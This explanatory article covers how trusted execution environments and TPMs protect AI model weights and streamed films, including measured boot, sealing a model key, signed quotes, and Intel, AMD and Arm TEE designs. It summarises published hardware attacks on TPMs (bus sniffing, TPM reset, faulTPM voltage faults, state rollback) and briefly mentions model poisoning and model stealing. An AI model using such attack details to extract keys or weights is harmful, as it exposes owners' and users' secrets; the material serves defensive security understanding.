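# Trusted execution environments and trusted platform modules for protecting AI models and digital content

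## What needs protecting, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that prevents the rest of the machine from reading or changing the program running inside it. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardized security component that stores cryptographic keys, performs a fixed set of functions with them and records what software a machine has loaded. All the major smartphone makers build TEEs into their phones, and most business laptops and servers ship with a TPM. Streaming services use TEEs to protect films, and AI companies have begun to use TEEs to protect their models.

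A streaming service has to send its films to televisions and phones that belong to viewers, any of whom may want to keep a copy. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, wrote in *The Trusted Execution Environment* (2015) that content owners must keep their films secure while ceding control of the device to its user. An AI company has much the same problem. Its product is a very large file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, discusses three places where the model may run: at a large cloud provider, at a smaller provider close to the users (which cuts delay), or on the customer's own premises. In each case, the owner wants the machine to use the weights without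 the machine's operator getting a copy.

### Why ordinary encryption falls short

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use by a processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, uses this division in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) and observes that encryption is now common for the first two states. It prevents someone who steals the disk or taps the cable from reading the data. But the machine has to decrypt the data before using it, because a video decoder cannot decode scrambled frames and multiplying scrambled weights normally gives a meaningless answer. The readable data, or plaintext, then sits in memory, often with the key, and on an ordinary computer whoever controls the operating system can read both.

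Homomorphic encryption is the exception. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. It is still very slow for language models. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first token of the answer took 43 seconds on eight graphics processors (GPUs), compared with 0.02 seconds on one GPU without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a similar workload to 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs, still about a thousand times the unencrypted figure.

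Speed is also a smaller problem for a model owner than exposure of the weights. In the system that Jayashankar and colleagues built, the server holds the weights in plaintext, so the encryption hides the user's prompt from the server but doesn't hide the model. It also doesn't prove that the server ran the right calculation. The method does little to protect films, because the picture has to reach the screen in readable form.

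### The assets

For a film, the main target is the decrypted but still compressed video, because copying it loses no quality. MovieLabs, the film studios' joint technology company, lists the ways such copies leak in its content-protection specification. Pirates often have a perfect copy on the day of release and, with films on disc, sometimes earlier. They can also record the decompressed picture as it travels to the display. The content keys that decrypt a film are as valuable as the film itself, because the encrypted file is easy to obtain and a leaked key of a few bytes lets anyone decrypt it.

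A model's owner needs to protect its weights, which number between hundreds of billions and a few trillion in the largest models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The architecture, meaning the order and layout of the model's mathematical operations, may also be secret. Users' prompts and the outputs they receive need protection too, because they can contain medical records, source code or legal advice. These belong to the user, so when a model is hosted, its owner, the user and the company that runs the machines each have reason to distrust the others.

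Hardware can protect a model's weights better than it can protect a film, because customers need only the model's outputs and the weights never have to leave the protected hardware. A film must leave it to be watched, and a camera can then record it. However, a model's outputs do carry information about the model. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques for AI, describes model stealing, in which an attacker sends many queries and works out the model's parameters or internal representations from the answers. Isolating the hardware does not stop this, since each query can look like normal use.

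### The adversaries

The main adversary for films is the paying user, who owns the device, can open its case and work on it for months, and needs to succeed only once, since one copy can be shared across the internet. Model owners face the same threat from business customers. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Contracts are the usual defence against such leaks. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers who receive weights to guard them as strictly as their own confidential information and to report any leak immediately. These terms give Mistral grounds to sue after a leak, but they do not stop an employee from copying the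 weights.

Malware differs because the device's owner is also a victim. A phone or server runs a huge amount of code, and an intruder who finds a flaw in the operating system can gain an administrator's powers. On a server that holds plaintext weights, the intruder can then copy them.

The cloud operator has those powers from the start. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software, under a controlling program called the hypervisor. The operator controls the hypervisor and through it the memory of every virtual machine. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of an AI company's encrypted hosting service, names the infrastructure provider as a party that could otherwise read anything in memory, and lists Cohere's own staff among the people to keep out. Engineers call the operating system, hypervisor and operator together the host,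 and TEE designers treat all of it as hostile. Another tenant renting a virtual machine on the same server has less power, and must break through the hypervisor or infer secrets from shared components such as the processor's cache. Cohere avoids this risk by giving each customer dedicated machines.

The Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to resist what it calls basic physical attacks: removing chilled memory chips before their data fades, reading signals on the wires between components, or plugging in a hostile device. It excludes attackers who scrape a chip open, probe it with an electron microscope, or tamper with the processor at the factory. It aims to make attacks uneconomic, but concedes that states and some academic laboratories do not judge attacks by their financial return. This matters more for AI than for films, because a film loses much of its value within months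 and mainly attracts pirates, while the weights of the most capable models may attract intelligence services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organization RAND that strongly recommends TEEs, with protection against physical attack, for models whose theft would be dangerous.

No TEE can force the host to cooperate. An operator can always switch the machine off, and both the Consortium and Cohere exclude availability from their promises.

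### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that unauthorized people cannot read something, and integrity means that they cannot change it, or at least not without detection. A film loses confidentiality when a perfect copy appears on a file-sharing site. Its license loses integrity when a viewer alters a 48-hour rental so that it never expires. The Mistral leak was a loss of confidentiality for a model. Oualha notes that attackers can also compromise a model's integrity by poisoning its weights directly or by poisoning its training data. A customer would then be running a model that has the familiar name but behaves as the attacker wishes.

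Secrecy also depends on the integrity of the program that handles the secret. Suppose someone alters a video player so that it saves each decrypted frame to disk. The film leaks even though the encryption is as strong as before and the player receives its key in the normal way. An owner therefore needs to know exactly which program will receive the key before handing it over.

### The cryptographic tools

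Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to scramble data and to unscramble it, and it is fast enough for films and weight files. The encrypted file can sit on an open server, and only the key, typically 16 or 32 bytes long, needs guarding. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that every practical encryption scheme depends on a hardness assumption, the belief that computers cannot solve a certain mathematical problem in any reasonable time. If such an assumption turns out to be wrong, programmers can replace an algorithm in software, but the Confidential Computing Consortium warns that replacing one built into a chip is generally impractical.

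A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. The hash of a program therefore identifies it exactly. When hardware hashes the software or configuration it loads, engineers call the result a measurement.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement by an authority that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Another certificate can cover the authority's own key, and so on up a chain to a root key that the checker already trusts. Web browsers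 follow such a chain every time they open a secure site.

Processor makers use the same arrangement for chips. In AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE for virtual machines, the hardware signs a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state, and a remote party checks the signature against AMD's certificate chain (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). All such claims depend on the key and code inside the chip, which are called its root of trust.

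### TEE and TPM

A TEE can run arbitrary programs, while a TPM performs only a fixed set of functions. Knodel and colleagues compare a TEE to a lockbox: the owner loads a program, data go in through a single opening, the result comes out, and nobody outside can watch or interfere in between. The program can be a video decoder or a language model, neither of which a TPM could run. A TPM generates and stores keys, signs and encrypts with them, and records what the machine has started. It can report this record to others or use it as a condition for releasing a secret. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a TPM protects its keys but cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives for signing are correct. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of attacks on TEEs, traces the difference between the two to hardware, since a TPM is an isolated external component and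 a TEE shares the main processor with untrusted programs. Sharing the processor lets a TEE use the machine's full power but also exposes some of its activity to attackers on the same processor.

Hardware security modules and secure elements are more similar to the TPM. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant appliance or card that protects keys in data centres. A secure element is a small chip of the kind found in SIM and payment cards. GlobalPlatform ranks secure elements above TEEs for physical security but below them for speed and storage.

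### From the TPM to confidential cloud machines

The TPM came out of the personal computer industry. In 1999 a group of companies formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which published version 1.1 of its specification in August 2001, according to FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity. In April 2003 Intel, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and HP founded the Trusted Computing Group to take over the work, Tech Monitor reported. David Challener, one of the TPM's designers, recalls in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that people then worried about viruses and about sending credit card numbers over the internet. His colleague David Grawrock remembers that companies and governments expected the chip to do "bad things" and needed a lot of persuading. The Trusted Computing Group released the current generation, TPM 2.0, in 2014 and in 2026 added algorithms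 that should withstand quantum computers.

*Historical insight into the development of Mobile TEEs* (2019), from Aalto University's Secure Systems Group, traces the history of phone TEEs through interviews with fifteen current and former Nokia employees. Nokia's engineers first wanted a separate security chip, which the company thought too expensive. A newly graduated engineer then proposed using the existing processor, with one extra status bit to mark whether it was in secure mode. The first phone with this design went on sale in 2004. Around 2003, the chip designer Arm had proposed a similar isolation for whole systems, which became TrustZone, now the basis of many phone TEEs. GlobalPlatform published its first TEE standard in 2010. The business case came from network operators, who wanted locks that tied subsidized phones to their networks, and regulators, who wanted serial numbers that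 thieves could not change. It had little to do with protecting the phone's owner. Digital rights management (DRM), the encryption and license rules that control who may use a piece of content, followed.

Early server TEEs protected single programs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) dates to 2013, protect one process in an area called an enclave. Developers found SGX hard to work with, and *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI in TEEs, lists complicated programming, poor compatibility with existing software and lost speed as the reasons. The next generation protects a whole virtual machine, so an existing operating system and its programs can run inside it unmodified. AMD published its memory-encryption design in 2016, and the current version, SEV-SNP, is available from the third generation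 of its EPYC server processors onward. Intel introduced its equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), in May 2021, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). However, large AI models do most of their work on GPUs, which had no such protection until NVIDIA built TEE functions into its H100 and later chips.

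## How a TPM stores keys and reports what a machine has booted

A TPM has its own protected memory and accepts only a fixed list of commands, so even the machine's administrator cannot read a private key out of it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) sets out the design of TPM 2.0. Firmware or the operating system sends a command, such as one to create a key or sign a hash, and the TPM returns a result. All the TPM's information about the machine comes from measurements that other components send to it, and it does not stop programs from running.

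### Keys, random numbers and storage

Every TPM holds a few large random numbers, called primary seeds, which never leave it. It derives its top-level keys from these seeds, and the same seed with the same parameters always gives the same key. The TPM can therefore recreate a key on demand instead of storing it, which saves scarce memory.

The endorsement key comes from one of these seeds and identifies the TPM. Outsiders can use its certificate, usually issued by the manufacturer, to check that the private half of the key is inside a genuine TPM. Because the key is unique to one TPM, companies that saw it in every transaction could link all of a user's activity. The Trusted Computing Group therefore encourages using separate signing keys for separate purposes.

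An attestation key is a key that the TPM uses to sign only hashes it has computed itself. The TPM begins every report about its own state with a fixed marker value, and it will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker. Without this rule, software could write a false report and get the TPM to sign it.

An outsider also needs to know that an attestation key belongs to a real TPM. A certificate authority can test this by encrypting a random challenge with the TPM's public endorsement key and naming the attestation key it is certifying. The TPM returns the challenge only if it holds both keys. The authority then issues a certificate for the attestation key, so anyone who later checks that key doesn't need to see the endorsement key.

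The storage hierarchy is a tree of keys whose top key is derived from another seed. This storage key encrypts other keys, which can encrypt further keys and small pieces of data. Most of these encrypted objects are kept on the machine's disk, and software loads them into the TPM when it needs them. Anyone with access to the disk can copy or delete them, but only that TPM can decrypt them. If the owner clears the TPM, it replaces the storage seed with a new random value, and everything encrypted under the old one becomes permanently unreadable.

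The TPM generates random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise or small variations in a clock. It uses them for keys and one-time values, and software can request them too.

Non-volatile storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off, holds the seeds and small values that the owner or the firmware saves there, along with monotonic counters, which software can raise but never lower. It also holds the number of failed password attempts, which lets the TPM slow down guessing and so makes a short PIN usable. Windows allows 32 wrong attempts and then only one every ten minutes, according to *faulTPM*, a study of AMD's TPMs (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023).

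### The extend rule and measured boot

A platform configuration register (PCR) holds a single hash, typically 32 bytes long. Software cannot write a value of its choice into it. It can only extend the register, and the TPM then calculates:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them.

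Suppose a PCR starts at zero and the machine measures its bootloader, b, and then its kernel, k, the core of the operating system. The register then holds H(H(0 || b) || k). Measuring them in the opposite order would give H(H(0 || k) || b), a different number. The order matters because a program that runs early can interfere with everything that runs after it.

An attacker also cannot undo an entry. To return the register to an earlier value V, they would need a measurement x for which H(PCR_old || x) equals V. Hash functions cannot be run backwards, so the attacker would have to guess, and a 256-bit hash would take about 2^256 guesses. The registers that record the boot process return to their starting values only when the TPM resets, which should happen only when the whole machine restarts.

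Measured boot applies this rule to every stage of startup. The processor first runs a small piece of code from the machine's manufacturer. This code hashes the next piece of firmware, extends the hash into a PCR and only then runs the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader does it for the kernel. A malicious bootloader therefore cannot prevent its own measurement, because the firmware sends its hash to the TPM before running it. On a PC, PCRs 0 to 7 hold this record. The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, because nobody can tell from one combined hash which components went into it. A checker can recompute the PCR value from the log and compare it with the value in the TPM.

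Measured boot lets any software run and records what it was. The Trusted Computing Group allows a machine to enter an insecure state as long as it reports that state accurately. Secure Boot, a separate PC feature, runs only software with an approved signature.

The first piece of code in the chain is its weak point, because nothing measures it before it runs. If attackers replace it, their version can send the TPM the measurements of clean software while running something else. The first piece of code is one of the machine's roots of trust, so nobody could detect the deception.

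### The signed quote

A remote checker has no reason to believe unsigned PCR values that a machine sends over the network, so the TPM can sign them in a statement called a quote. The checker first sends a random number, called a nonce, and a list of the PCRs to report. The TPM hashes the selected values together, adds the nonce, its clock reading and a count of its restarts, and signs the result with an attestation key. The checker then verifies the key's certificate, the signature and the nonce, compares the quote with the PCR values and the log, and looks up each log entry in a list of acceptable software.

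The nonce shows that the quote is fresh. Without it, a machine could save a quote from a clean start and send it again after someone had installed malware.

A quote covers what the machine loaded. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running kernel, the PCRs stay the same, and the next quote reports the same values. The endorsement certificate also doesn't identify the machine the TPM is attached to. The machine's manufacturer can issue a second certificate confirming the physical connection between the two. TEEs issue similar signed reports about the programs inside them.

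### Sealing a model key to a boot state

A TPM can seal a secret by encrypting it together with a policy, and it then decrypts the secret only when the policy is satisfied. A policy can require certain PCR values, a PIN or both, and it can list alternative sets of conditions. The best-known use of sealing is BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. By default, BitLocker seals the disk's master key to PCRs 7 and 11 (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025, *Not Discrete Enough*). Windows extends PCR 11 as soon as it has the key, so that programs starting later cannot unseal the key.

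The same method works for a model. Suppose an AI company installs a server at a customer's site, with the weights in an encrypted file and a 32-byte key K that decrypts them. To keep the example short, let one PCR record the firmware f, the bootloader b and the kernel k. After an approved start, the register holds:

P = H(H(H(0 || f) || b) || k)

The company seals K to the value P and stores the sealed object on the disk next to the model. At every normal start, the machine makes the same three measurements, which produce P. The TPM checks this value against the policy and releases K, and the server uses K to decrypt the weights. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot unseal K or decrypt the weights, because that computer's TPM lacks the storage key.

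If someone replaces the bootloader with a different one, b′, the register holds H(H(H(0 || f) || b′) || k), which does not match P. The TPM returns an error, K stays encrypted, and the model file is unreadable. This happens whether b′ is a malicious program or a security patch, because the TPM checks only whether the hash matches.

Before installing a legitimate update and restarting, the administrator must therefore unseal K while the old software is still running, calculate the PCR value that the new bootloader will produce, and seal K again to that value. Otherwise, the machine will need a second copy of the key from somewhere else. BitLocker prompts its user for a recovery key in this situation. The AI company would have to keep a copy of K on its own premises and provide it again.

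An attacker who saved a copy of the old sealed object could restore the old bootloader, which may have a known flaw, and the TPM would release K. The company can prevent this by adding a monotonic counter to the policy and raising the counter with every update, so that older sealed objects stop working.

Resealing for every patch is laborious across many machines. One alternative is to record who signed a component instead of its exact hash. PCR 7 partly does this. It records the Secure Boot settings and the certificate that approved the bootloader, so a routine update approved by the same certificate leaves it unchanged. However, every program approved by that certificate then passes, including old versions with flaws. The Trusted Computing Group notes that it is often necessary to record both the signer and the component's details, so that a checker can reject particular versions.

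### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

The specification defines what a TPM does but lets manufacturers choose how to build it. The three common forms all accept the same commands, but their security depends on different parts of the machine.

| Type | Where it runs | Where it keeps its lasting state | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate chip on the motherboard | Inside the chip | The wires between the chip and the processor |
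| Firmware | A TEE inside the main processor or its security coprocessor | Encrypted, in the flash chip that also holds the machine's firmware | Flaws in that TEE, and replacement of the flash contents |
| Virtual | Software that serves one virtual machine | Files or memory that the host manages | The host, unless a TEE protects the virtual TPM |

Discrete TPMs resist tampering best and often have formal security certification. Firmware TPMs cost less, and *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern PCs rely on them. A virtual TPM gives each virtual machine its own keys and PCRs, which is convenient in a cloud. But the cloud operator controls an ordinary virtual TPM, and an operator who can read its memory can take its keys and sign any quote. It therefore protects the tenant against outsiders but does little to protect them from the operator.

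Specialists disagree about whether discrete or firmware TPMs are safer. In 2023 Jacob and colleagues preferred firmware TPMs for machines that unlock without a PIN and discrete TPMs for nearly everything else. In 2025 Werling and colleagues, from the same Berlin laboratory, concluded that a TPM inside the processor is better overall. Dell still builds discrete TPMs into its business PCs and argues that firmware TPMs have their own security trade-offs. The published attacks show that much of the disagreement depends on whether a person will be there to type a PIN.

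### Published attacks

The simplest attack on a discrete TPM is to record the signals between it and the processor. When the TPM unseals a disk key, it sends the key across the motherboard to the processor, and by default Windows leaves this traffic unencrypted. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* describes how a researcher recorded the traffic with inexpensive equipment, recovered the master key and decrypted the drive. The attacker needs to open the case and know the layout of that model of computer. The usual remedy is to require a PIN before the TPM releases the key. TPM 2.0 can also encrypt the values it sends, and Dell noted in 2024 that Ubuntu's disk encryption used this feature. Dell's business PCs can change a PCR value when someone opens the case, which stops the TPM from releasing the key.

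Encrypting the traffic on the wires does not stop an attack that Werling, Zahin and Seifert carried out on a laptop and a desktop computer. They reset the TPM while the rest of the machine kept running, which broke the assumption that the two always restart together. The reset returned the PCRs to zero. The researchers then fed in the measurements of a normal Windows start, so the TPM released the BitLocker key to a system under their control. They needed less than ten minutes of physical access, the ability to start their own operating system, and a few dollars' worth of cables. A PIN also defeats this attack. Another researcher had found the underlying weakness in first-generation TPMs in 2004.

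The faulTPM attack on AMD's firmware TPMs takes longer and recovers much more. Jacob and colleagues needed two to three hours of access to the machine and equipment costing under $200. They disturbed the power supply of the security coprocessor that runs the TPM to extract a secret unique to that chip. The secret let them decrypt the TPM's entire stored state and open any sealed object, whatever PCR values or PIN its policy required. Because this secret never changes, an attacker who had the computer once, for example before delivery, would later need only a new copy of its flash memory to decrypt the TPM's state.

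AMD cannot fix the affected processors (the first three generations of its Zen design) with a software update, because the weakness lies in the hardware and in permanently stored code. A strong passphrase still helps if the encryption itself depends on it. BitLocker's PIN option works this way, so an attacker who has broken the TPM must still guess the PIN. Jacob and colleagues estimated that this takes half a second for a four-digit PIN, 34 minutes for a typical ten-character password and about two years for one of twenty characters. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll relied on the TPM alone to check the PIN, so breaking the TPM exposed the disk key immediately. The researchers proposed a fix to the tool's developers.

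*Hello Again* describes a rollback attack, in which the attacker restores an old copy of the TPM's state, including its count of wrong PINs. A firmware TPM keeps this state in the flash chip, encrypted but physically accessible. Newer machines have counters in the flash chip that should expose an outdated copy. Werling and colleagues found that one leading brand of flash chip leaked the key protecting these counters, and that AMD's processors did not check whether a counter had increased. Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted an old copy immediately. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs at one every ten minutes should take 69 days, but it took the researchers at most 40 hours. For BitLocker with a six-digit PIN, the maximum time fell from 19 years to 20 days.

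They reported the flaws to the chip makers and to Microsoft, but none of them had committed to fixing the causes when the paper appeared in November 2026. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum length for Windows login PINs to six digits. The attack also matters for sealed models, because restoring the TPM's old state would return its monotonic counters to their old values, and the company in the example above relied on those counters to retire outdated sealed objects.

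Some attacks do not require opening the machine. TPM-FAIL, published in 2020, showed that an attacker could learn about a TPM's private keys by timing how long it takes to produce signatures. The flaw affected Intel's firmware TPMs and discrete chips from STMicroelectronics, and both companies fixed it with firmware updates.

The remedy that recurs in these studies, a PIN typed at startup, is hard to apply to AI servers. A server has to restart at night after a security update, when nobody is there to type the PIN, and Jacob and colleagues note that this limits the use of discrete TPMs for encrypting server disks. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* recommends Network Unlock, which lets a machine start without a PIN as long as it has a wired connection to a particular server on the company's network. A stolen machine stays locked because it loses that connection, but an operator who can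 open the machine in its usual place still has it.

### Current specification and quantum computers

TPMs have mostly used RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography for their endorsement and attestation keys. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both, allowing its owner to forge quotes. The latest version of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* specification, version 185 from March 2026, adds two algorithms that the US standards institute NIST has standardized to resist such computers. ML-KEM protects secrets in transit and can be used for endorsement keys, while ML-DSA produces signatures and can be used for attestation keys. The Trusted Computing Group explains that with ML-KEM, an adversary who records encrypted traffic today should not be able to read it later.

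A new specification does not change chips that are already in use. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) separates TPMs that meet the new requirements from those that could meet them after an update. The update process must itself withstand quantum attacks, or an attacker could forge the update. In August 2026 the group was still preparing its certification programme for the new TPMs, so buyers had to rely on manufacturers' claims. A new TPM also does not protect other parts of the machine that still use the old algorithms.

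### Measuring a model, and the limit of a TPM

The Trusted Computing Group lets implementers measure anything meaningful, including plain data, so a server can measure a model as well as its software. The serving program hashes the weight file while loading it and extends the result into a PCR that the boot process does not use. The main processor does the hashing, and the TPM receives only the short result. A quote then covers the firmware, the kernel, the serving program and the exact version of the weights, and others can check it without seeing the weights. An AI company can use it to check that a partner's server has loaded an unaltered copy. A customer who knows the right hash can check that a service has loaded the advertised model and not a cheaper one.

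This check depends on the serving program, which measures the weights. The checker must know from the earlier entries that the program is genuine, and must trust it to run the same weights it measured. Hashing a large file can also be slow. A processor that hashes two gigabytes per second needs more than eight minutes for a terabyte. If someone alters the weights in memory after the measurement, the PCR still holds the original hash.

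Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the TPM releases an unsealed model key to the operating system, and the key and the decrypted weights then sit in ordinary memory. The operating system's controls must then protect both, as Jacob and colleagues note for disk encryption. This is good enough for a laptop whose owner trusts the operating system and fears the theft of the machine while it is switched off. But it does not stop a server's administrator or a cloud operator from copying the weights from memory, even while every PCR holds the approved value.

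Even if the key stayed inside the TPM, the decrypted data would still end up in the same ordinary memory. TPM 2.0 has an optional command for decrypting data directly, but it returns the result to that memory. The same limit applies to decrypted video.

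## How a TEE isolates a program and proves what is running

A TEE prevents the operating system from reading a program and its decrypted data while they are in memory. *Hardware-supported Trusted Execution Environments* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) compared 31 designs and found two ways of enforcing this. With logical isolation, the processor checks each memory access against a record of who may use that memory and blocks any that is not allowed. With cryptographic isolation, outsiders can read the memory but find only encrypted data. Intel SGX uses access checks to block hostile software and encryption to protect against someone who taps the memory chips.

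A running program also leaves data in the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. In all the designs that Schneider and colleagues studied, the processor or a small piece of trusted code clears the registers before another program runs.

### Arm TrustZone

TrustZone divides one processor into two "worlds". The normal world runs Android or another ordinary operating system and its apps. The secure world runs a much smaller trusted operating system and a few programs. These programs first handled device secrets and secure startup, and Arm notes that they now also handle payments and media protection.

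When an app needs one of these services, for example to check a fingerprint, its request goes through the normal kernel to the secure monitor, firmware that runs at the processor's highest privilege level. The monitor saves the normal world's registers, loads the secure world's registers and changes the status bit that marks which world is running. The trusted operating system handles the request, and the monitor switches back to the normal world.

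Each memory access carries the value of this bit, and the memory hardware rejects normal-world requests, even from the kernel, for addresses reserved for the secure world. The protection works in only one direction. Secure-world code can read and change the normal world's memory, according to the security research firm Azeria Labs. It can also use all of the device's hardware, so a manufacturer can reserve a component such as the fingerprint reader for the secure world.

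TrustZone does not encrypt memory, although a chip maker can add encryption. The user has to trust the chip, its startup firmware, the monitor and the trusted operating system. A serious flaw in the trusted operating system can expose both the normal world and every secure program on the phone. Schneider and colleagues describe TrustZone as a set of hardware building blocks from which manufacturers make a TEE. They found no attestation mechanism in it, so phone makers have to supply their own.

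### Intel SGX

SGX protects part of a single program and keeps the operating system outside the protected area. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes its aim as protecting a computation when the kernel, the hypervisor and all other privileged software may be malicious.

To create an enclave, the operating system copies the enclave's code and data into a reserved region of memory in four-kilobyte pages. The processor records which enclave owns each page and the address where the page belongs. It also hashes the pages, their positions and their permissions into a measurement. A final instruction completes the measurement, and the enclave can then run. The code comes from ordinary memory in readable form, so it should contain no secrets. The enclave receives those after attestation.

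The rest of the program can call the enclave only at fixed entry points. The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and how much memory it gets, but the processor blocks every outside attempt to read or change the enclave's pages. According to a talk at the virtualization conference KVM Forum (2018), the enclave can read and write the surrounding program's memory, which is how it collects inputs and returns results.

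The processor encrypts enclave data on its way to the memory chips, but the data are in plaintext inside the processor. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so the access checks are needed to keep the enclaves apart. The user has to trust only the processor, a few enclaves that Intel supplies for attestation, and the program in the enclave. However, the enclave still depends on the untrusted operating system for files and network connections, so its programmers must treat everything from outside as suspect.

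### Confidential virtual machines

AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so customers have to trust its entire operating system, which is far more code than an SGX enclave usually contains. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time.

AMD built its design in three stages. SEV, from 2016, encrypted each virtual machine's memory under a separate key. SEV-ES, from 2017, also encrypted the registers whenever the hypervisor took over the processor. According to AMD's white paper *AMD SEV-SNP* (2020), both assumed that the hypervisor might have flaws but was not hostile. A hostile hypervisor could do damage without the key, for example by replacing an encrypted page with an older copy. Under SEV-SNP, the third stage, a virtual machine that reads its private memory must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

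A reverse map table enforces most of this rule. It has one entry for each four-kilobyte page, recording the page's owner and the virtual machine's address for that page. The processor checks the table on every write, so the hypervisor cannot overwrite a virtual machine's page. The hypervisor also cannot make two of the virtual machine's addresses point to the same page.

The hypervisor could still try to swap pages. Suppose a virtual machine has written data at its address A, which corresponds to physical page X. The hypervisor assigns the virtual machine a new page Y and makes A point to Y, so the data seem to vanish. SEV-SNP makes every newly assigned page unusable until the virtual machine approves it, so the next use of A causes an error. Because the virtual machine already approved A at startup, the error reveals the attack. This defense works only if the virtual machine's operating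 system never approves the same address twice.

TDX assigns much of this work to the TDX module, software that Intel writes and signs. Intel's white paper on Trust Domain Extensions describes a special processor mode and a reserved memory range for the module, both closed to all other code. The hypervisor must call the module to create, run or delete a confidential virtual machine. When the virtual machine pauses, the module saves the contents of its registers in protected memory and clears the registers before the hypervisor regains control. The module also gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, which the processor stops other software from using.

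When a hypervisor reads a virtual machine's private memory, TDX returns a fixed pattern. AMD's 2020 design lets the hypervisor read the encrypted data, on the grounds that encryption already hides the contents.

Both designs let a virtual machine mark some pages as shared so that it can exchange data with disks and networks. The host can read these pages, so AMD recommends that customers encrypt their disks and use protocols such as HTTPS for network traffic.

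| Design | What it isolates | What enforces the isolation | Memory encryption | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | A secure world with its own operating system | A processor status bit, the secure monitor and checks on memory addresses | Not part of the design | The chip, its startup firmware, the monitor and the trusted operating system |
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The processor's ownership record for each page | One key for all enclaves | The processor, Intel's attestation enclaves and the program in the enclave |
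| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The reverse map table and AMD's security coprocessor | One key per virtual machine | AMD's chip and firmware, and all software in the virtual machine |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The TDX module and a special processor mode | One key per virtual machine | Intel's processor, the module and its loader, an Intel attestation enclave, and all software in the virtual machine |

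### Encryption, integrity and replay

Memory encryption has to be fast, because the processor reads and writes memory billions of times a second. Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But the same data at the same address, under the same key, always produces the same ciphertext.

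An attacker who can look at the memory only once, for example after stealing the chips, learns almost nothing from this, but one who can watch it continuously learns more. Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on memory protection that such an attacker can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block, matching ciphertexts to the values they stand for. If a block only ever holds "yes" or "no", two entries are enough. Programmers can counter this by mixing random numbers into the data, but they have to use new ones for every write, which takes extra memory.

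Encryption also does not reveal changes. An attacker who overwrites a block of ciphertext cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but the processor will still decrypt it, and the program will continue with a meaningless value. To detect this, the processor can store a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the data, the address and a secret key, next to each 64-byte line of memory. On the next read, it recalculates the code and compares the two. The code in TDX is 28 bits long, so a random forgery has about one chance in 268 million of passing. A failed check shuts down the virtual machine. The codes take up space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction, so turning them on makes the hardware somewhat less reliable.

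A replay attack defeats the code. Suppose a program keeps count of how many more queries a customer may make. While the count is 1,000, an attacker with a device on the memory wires copies the encrypted line that holds it, along with the line's code. When the count reaches zero, the attacker puts both back. They are genuine and belong to that address, so the check succeeds and the customer has 1,000 queries again.

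The first version of SGX detected replays with counters. Every write to a line raised its counter, and the processor included the counter in the authentication code, so an old line no longer matched. The counters were also in memory, where an attacker could restore old values, so a second level of counters protected the first, and so on up to a top level inside the processor. Each added level multiplies the protected memory by eight, so protecting 512 gigabytes instead of 128 megabytes, which is 8^4 times as much, takes four more levels. Johnson and colleagues at Intel decided that reading those extra levels would slow servers down too much.

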